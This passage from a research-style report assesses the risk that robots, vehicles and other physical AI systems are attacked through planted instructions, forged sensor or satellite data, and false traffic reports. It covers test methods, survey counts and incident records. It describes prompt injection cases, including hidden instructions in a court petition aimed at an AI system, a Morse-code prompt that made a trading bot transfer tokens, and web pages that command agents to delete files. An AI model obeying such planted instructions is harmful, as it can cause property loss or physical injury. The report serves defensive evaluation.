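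The date had not changed by August 2026, when EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) described an amendment that had taken effect on July 27. The amendment puts the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation instead of the EU's AI Act, and gives the Commission until August 2, 2028 to write them. A vision system that stops a machine when it detects a person would be an example of such AI. From January 2027, its manufacturer will therefore have to protect it against corruption, perhaps a year and a half before the detailed AI requirements arrive.

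## What do test results say about the risk to machines in use?

Tests show that outsiders can make many physically acting systems misbehave, but they don't show how often this will happen to machines in use. A success rate measures how often attempted attacks work under conditions the researchers chose. Outside tests, false satellite positions have affected many ships and aircraft, but there seems to be no documented case of physical harm from an instruction planted in something a robot read.

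### Why success rates can't be ranked

Each research team decides what counts as a successful attack, and the teams measure success at different points between the attacker's text and the machine's movement. Ling and colleagues counted a word in the model's output as success, Samarakoon and colleagues counted a choice of item and basket, and Sun and Zhang sometimes counted a changed settings file.

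Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot accepts 90% of planted instructions, that 60% of those yield a workable plan, and that the robot carries out half of those plans. The share of attacks that end in the physical outcome is

$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.27$$

or 27%. Three teams could test this robot and correctly report success rates of 90%, 54% and 27%. Now suppose a second robot accepts only 50% of planted instructions, but turns 90% of those into workable plans and carries out 90% of the plans. Its physical rate is 40.5%. A study that counts accepted instructions would rank the first robot as more vulnerable, and a study that counts movements would rank the second.

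In tests of false scene descriptions by Liu, Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna had a lower rate of successful attack plans than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not a lower rate of completed attacks. Plan rates can't be converted into completed-attack rates with a standard discount, because the ratio of completed attacks to successful plans ranged from 43% to 72% across nine combinations of model and simulator.

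An attack's measured success rate also depends on which tasks are counted. Liu, Wang and colleagues counted only tasks that the agent could complete without interference. In one simulator, DeepSeek completed 45% of its tasks under normal conditions, and the attack achieved its goal in 47% of those. If the attack achieved nothing in the remaining tasks, its success rate across all tasks would be 21%. A reader comparing results from two teams that count tasks differently might therefore see a difference that doesn't exist.

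Even an attack success rate based on completed movements does not measure risk, because it leaves out how often attacks are attempted. A 27% success rate would mean about 27 harmful outcomes in a year with 100 attempts and none in a year without any.

### What researchers have studied

The survey by Liu and colleagues at Wuhan University covers 58 attack records and 61 defence records up to August 15, 2026. The table shows how many records involve each of eight parts of the system. A record can count in several rows, so an attack that uses a printed patch in a camera's view to change a robot arm's movements counts under both sensors and action interfaces.

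| Part of the system | Attack records (of 58) | Defence records (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, microphones and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Action interfaces, such as code and movement commands | 29 | 46 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Signs and other text in the surroundings | 10 | 5 |
| Networks and external services | 6 | 2 |
| World state and positioning | 4 | 8 |
| Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
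| Retrieved context and memory | 2 | 2 |

Liu and colleagues warn that "paper count is not risk magnitude". They attribute the many papers on sensors and actions partly to the popularity of vision-language-action models and partly to how easily researchers can build numerical tests for images and movements. They also think the lack of work on memory does not reflect the systems that companies are building.

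The small numbers also depend on how the survey classifies attacks. It counts Jiao and colleagues' attack, which used poisoned documents to trigger behaviour already hidden in a model, as a supply-chain attack rather than a memory attack. The survey doesn't cover studies of memory in ordinary software agents. It also leaves out most satellite spoofing of ships and aircraft, so the route with the most real incidents hardly appears in the table.

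Fewer than a third of the attack records list a real robot in the test setup. Even this share overstates the physical evidence, because in one of those studies, by Samarakoon and colleagues, the robot arm did not move.

### What has happened outside tests

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, added 148 entries between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups them by theme, and 18 concern machines and other systems operating in the physical world. None of the first 16 has a title that mentions a planted instruction or a forged signal. They include a Waymo car that reportedly drove into a flooded road, a delivery robot that crashed into a bus shelter after failing to detect the glass, and a US Navy unmanned vessel that reportedly capsized a support boat after receiving a command by mistake.

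The same batch does contain attacks on software through planted or disguised instructions. Someone reportedly hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. An X user reportedly used a Morse code prompt to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. So the database records such attacks when someone reports them, and people are already trying them where success can bring money or a legal advantage.

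Atherton cautions that the number of entries on a subject doesn't measure how often such harm occurs. The number partly reflects what the editors chose to research, as with a large group of entries from Kosovo. Entries can also be added years after the event, and one of the 18 physical cases concerns an operation in May 2023.

Robots have also injured people in incidents that showed no sign of an attacker. In Hubei, China, a humanoid robot giving a martial arts demonstration kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes a dancing robot that failed to detect a child and hit the child in the face.

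An attack could be hard to recognise among accidents like these. On November 9, 2026, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved and hit a stone wall, according to the city's notice in the AI Incident Database. Nobody was hurt. The city gave the cause as unknown, and nothing suggests an attack. But if a forged signal had made the bus detect a vehicle that wasn't there, the bus's record could look much the same. The people on board could say whether the vehicle was real, but an empty delivery robot has nobody on board to ask.

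People do plant instructions for AI agents on web pages, but most are crude. Google searched a public archive of web pages for known patterns of planted instructions. Most of what it found looked like experiments or pranks, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some sites carried commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. SecurityWeek reports that other instructions were meant to keep AI agents away or improve a site's search ranking, and that some were malicious. Google's search left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. A search for known patterns can also miss new ones.

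In industry, the security company Waterfall counted 57 cyber incidents with physical effects in 2025. That was 25% fewer than the year before, but it expects the decline to be temporary, according to FHI's *New insights into OT cyber threats*. States and politically motivated hackers accounted for 14 of the incidents, up from seven in 2024. Dale Peterson's *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* (2026) argues that percentages mean little with numbers this small. Attacks by states fell from six to three, while those by political hackers rose from one to 11.

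The 57 incidents cover cyberattacks of every kind, so the total doesn't show how many used false information, though some did. Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) highlights grounded and misdirected ships, and recommends several independent checks on outside inputs such as GPS. Official investigators have been more cautious about such cases. Swedish investigators blamed the *Meshka* grounding on poor planning, and the published record doesn't yet establish why the airliner near Bacău left its path.

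| Route | What has happened outside tests | Why cases could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, invitations and web pages | Attempts against software, but no known physical harm | The machine may appear to be following its owner's request |
| Signs, notes and speech | No known case of harm | The sign may be gone before anyone investigates |
| Cameras and lidar | Crashes and missed objects, with no known link to an attack | A forged signal can look like an ordinary fault |
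| Satellite positioning | False positions on many ships and aircraft, with disputed links to accidents | Crews may not notice small errors |
| Traffic data and ride bookings | A false jam in Berlin and the Waymo booking prank | Companies publish little about false reports |
| Grid and plant data | Cyberattacks with physical effects, but few details about false data | Operators may keep incidents private |

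### Are defences falling behind?

Sun and Zhang argue that safety has not kept pace with what general-purpose models can do with a robot. They cite their own results, which included no refusals, and real-world tests of picking up and placing objects, where the best models came close to the top score without being trained for robotics. A company can therefore use such a model to control a robot arm without first collecting examples of the task, a step that used to slow deployment.

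Several surveys support this view. Feng and colleagues contend that the industry concentrates on accuracy and cost and treats security as an afterthought. Li and colleagues argue that each new capability gives attackers another target, and that an error in perception can spread to everything that depends on it. But these surveys cover research, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what manufacturers have left unprotected. Liu and colleagues found more defence records than attack records from 2025 (27 against 21) but fewer from the first seven and a half months of 2026 (23 against 30), so the number of papers doesn't show defences falling steadily behind either.

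The risk may be lower than research attacks suggest, because products differ from research prototypes and attackers have easier methods. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that most published road-sign attacks failed on the commercial cars they tested. Dorzhiev concedes that anyone with the access needed for his attack on a robot's distance readings could have commanded the motors directly.

Attackers have taken control of commercial machines through direct access, without needing to feed them false information. The OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) reports that the security researcher Andreas Makris, working from Germany, took control of Yarbo mowers in the United States and nearly ran over a journalist. Waterfall describes a Russian state attack on small power generators in Poland as a warning about attackers who make control equipment unusable, although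 the power stayed on in that case.

Whether direct access is easier than sending false information depends on the route. A calendar invitation requires only an email address, and one satellite transmitter can mislead every ship within range without breaking into any of them. False information is probably easier in those cases, and it may become more attractive to attackers as manufacturers fix flaws like those in the lawnmowers.

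The two views also partly concern different machines. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested a narrow feature in commercial cars, while Sun and Zhang tested general-purpose agents that can rewrite a robot's settings. A car's resistance to stickers is weak evidence that a robot arm will ignore a false email.

The lack of known harm from planted instructions is only weak evidence for the more reassuring view, because robots that could be attacked this way have barely entered service. If 1,000 such robots worked for a year with no recorded harmful attack, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about three attacks per 1,000 robots a year, or 3,000 a year in a fleet of a million. If investigators recognised only one attack in ten, that upper limit would be 30,000. Attackers may also take more interest in a million robots than in a thousand.

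### Tests that could settle the question

A decisive test would use a product as sold, with its normal settings and defences. The attacker would have only an outsider's access, limited to actions like sending an email or putting up a sign, and the testers would count the physical results. The same team would also attack a research prototype doing the same tasks.

If defences are falling behind, attacks should often succeed on the product too, and more often as manufacturers install more capable models. If products are much safer than prototypes, attacks should succeed far less often on the product. A second team with the same budget could try to take over the product directly. Comparing the time and money each team needed would show which method was easier.

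These tests have to be closed-loop, meaning the machine acts, its surroundings change, and it acts again on what it then senses. *BadWAM* (2026) runs closed-loop tests in simulation on models that both choose a robot's actions and predict what it will sense next. The researchers recalculate the attack each time the robot replans, so the test includes errors that build up over several plans.

Liu and colleagues propose testing first in standard simulators, then with realistic sensor conditions, and finally on a real robot. They want testers to try every type of attack on the same tasks and record what happens in the model, the plan, the commands and the physical world. Those records would show where each attack stopped, and so whether a defence blocked it or the robot was simply unable to carry it out. Testers should also report how often a defence interrupts harmless work, since a robot that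 refuses every task would never carry out an attack.

Safety is one reason tests on real robots are scarce. *BadWAM* used only simulation because it searched for commands that make a robot fail, and the physical consequences couldn't be limited in advance. For dangerous tests, Liu and colleagues recommend cages, soft targets, low speed and force, and an independent emergency stop. But low speed can make a machine look safer than it is, as it may have in the road-sign tests.

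The tests would also need to be much larger. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a team needs about 300 independent attempts without a success. The road-sign tests made three per combination. Testers would also need to write new planted emails after each failure, as a real attacker could, because repeating one email 300 times would show only that the machine resists that email.
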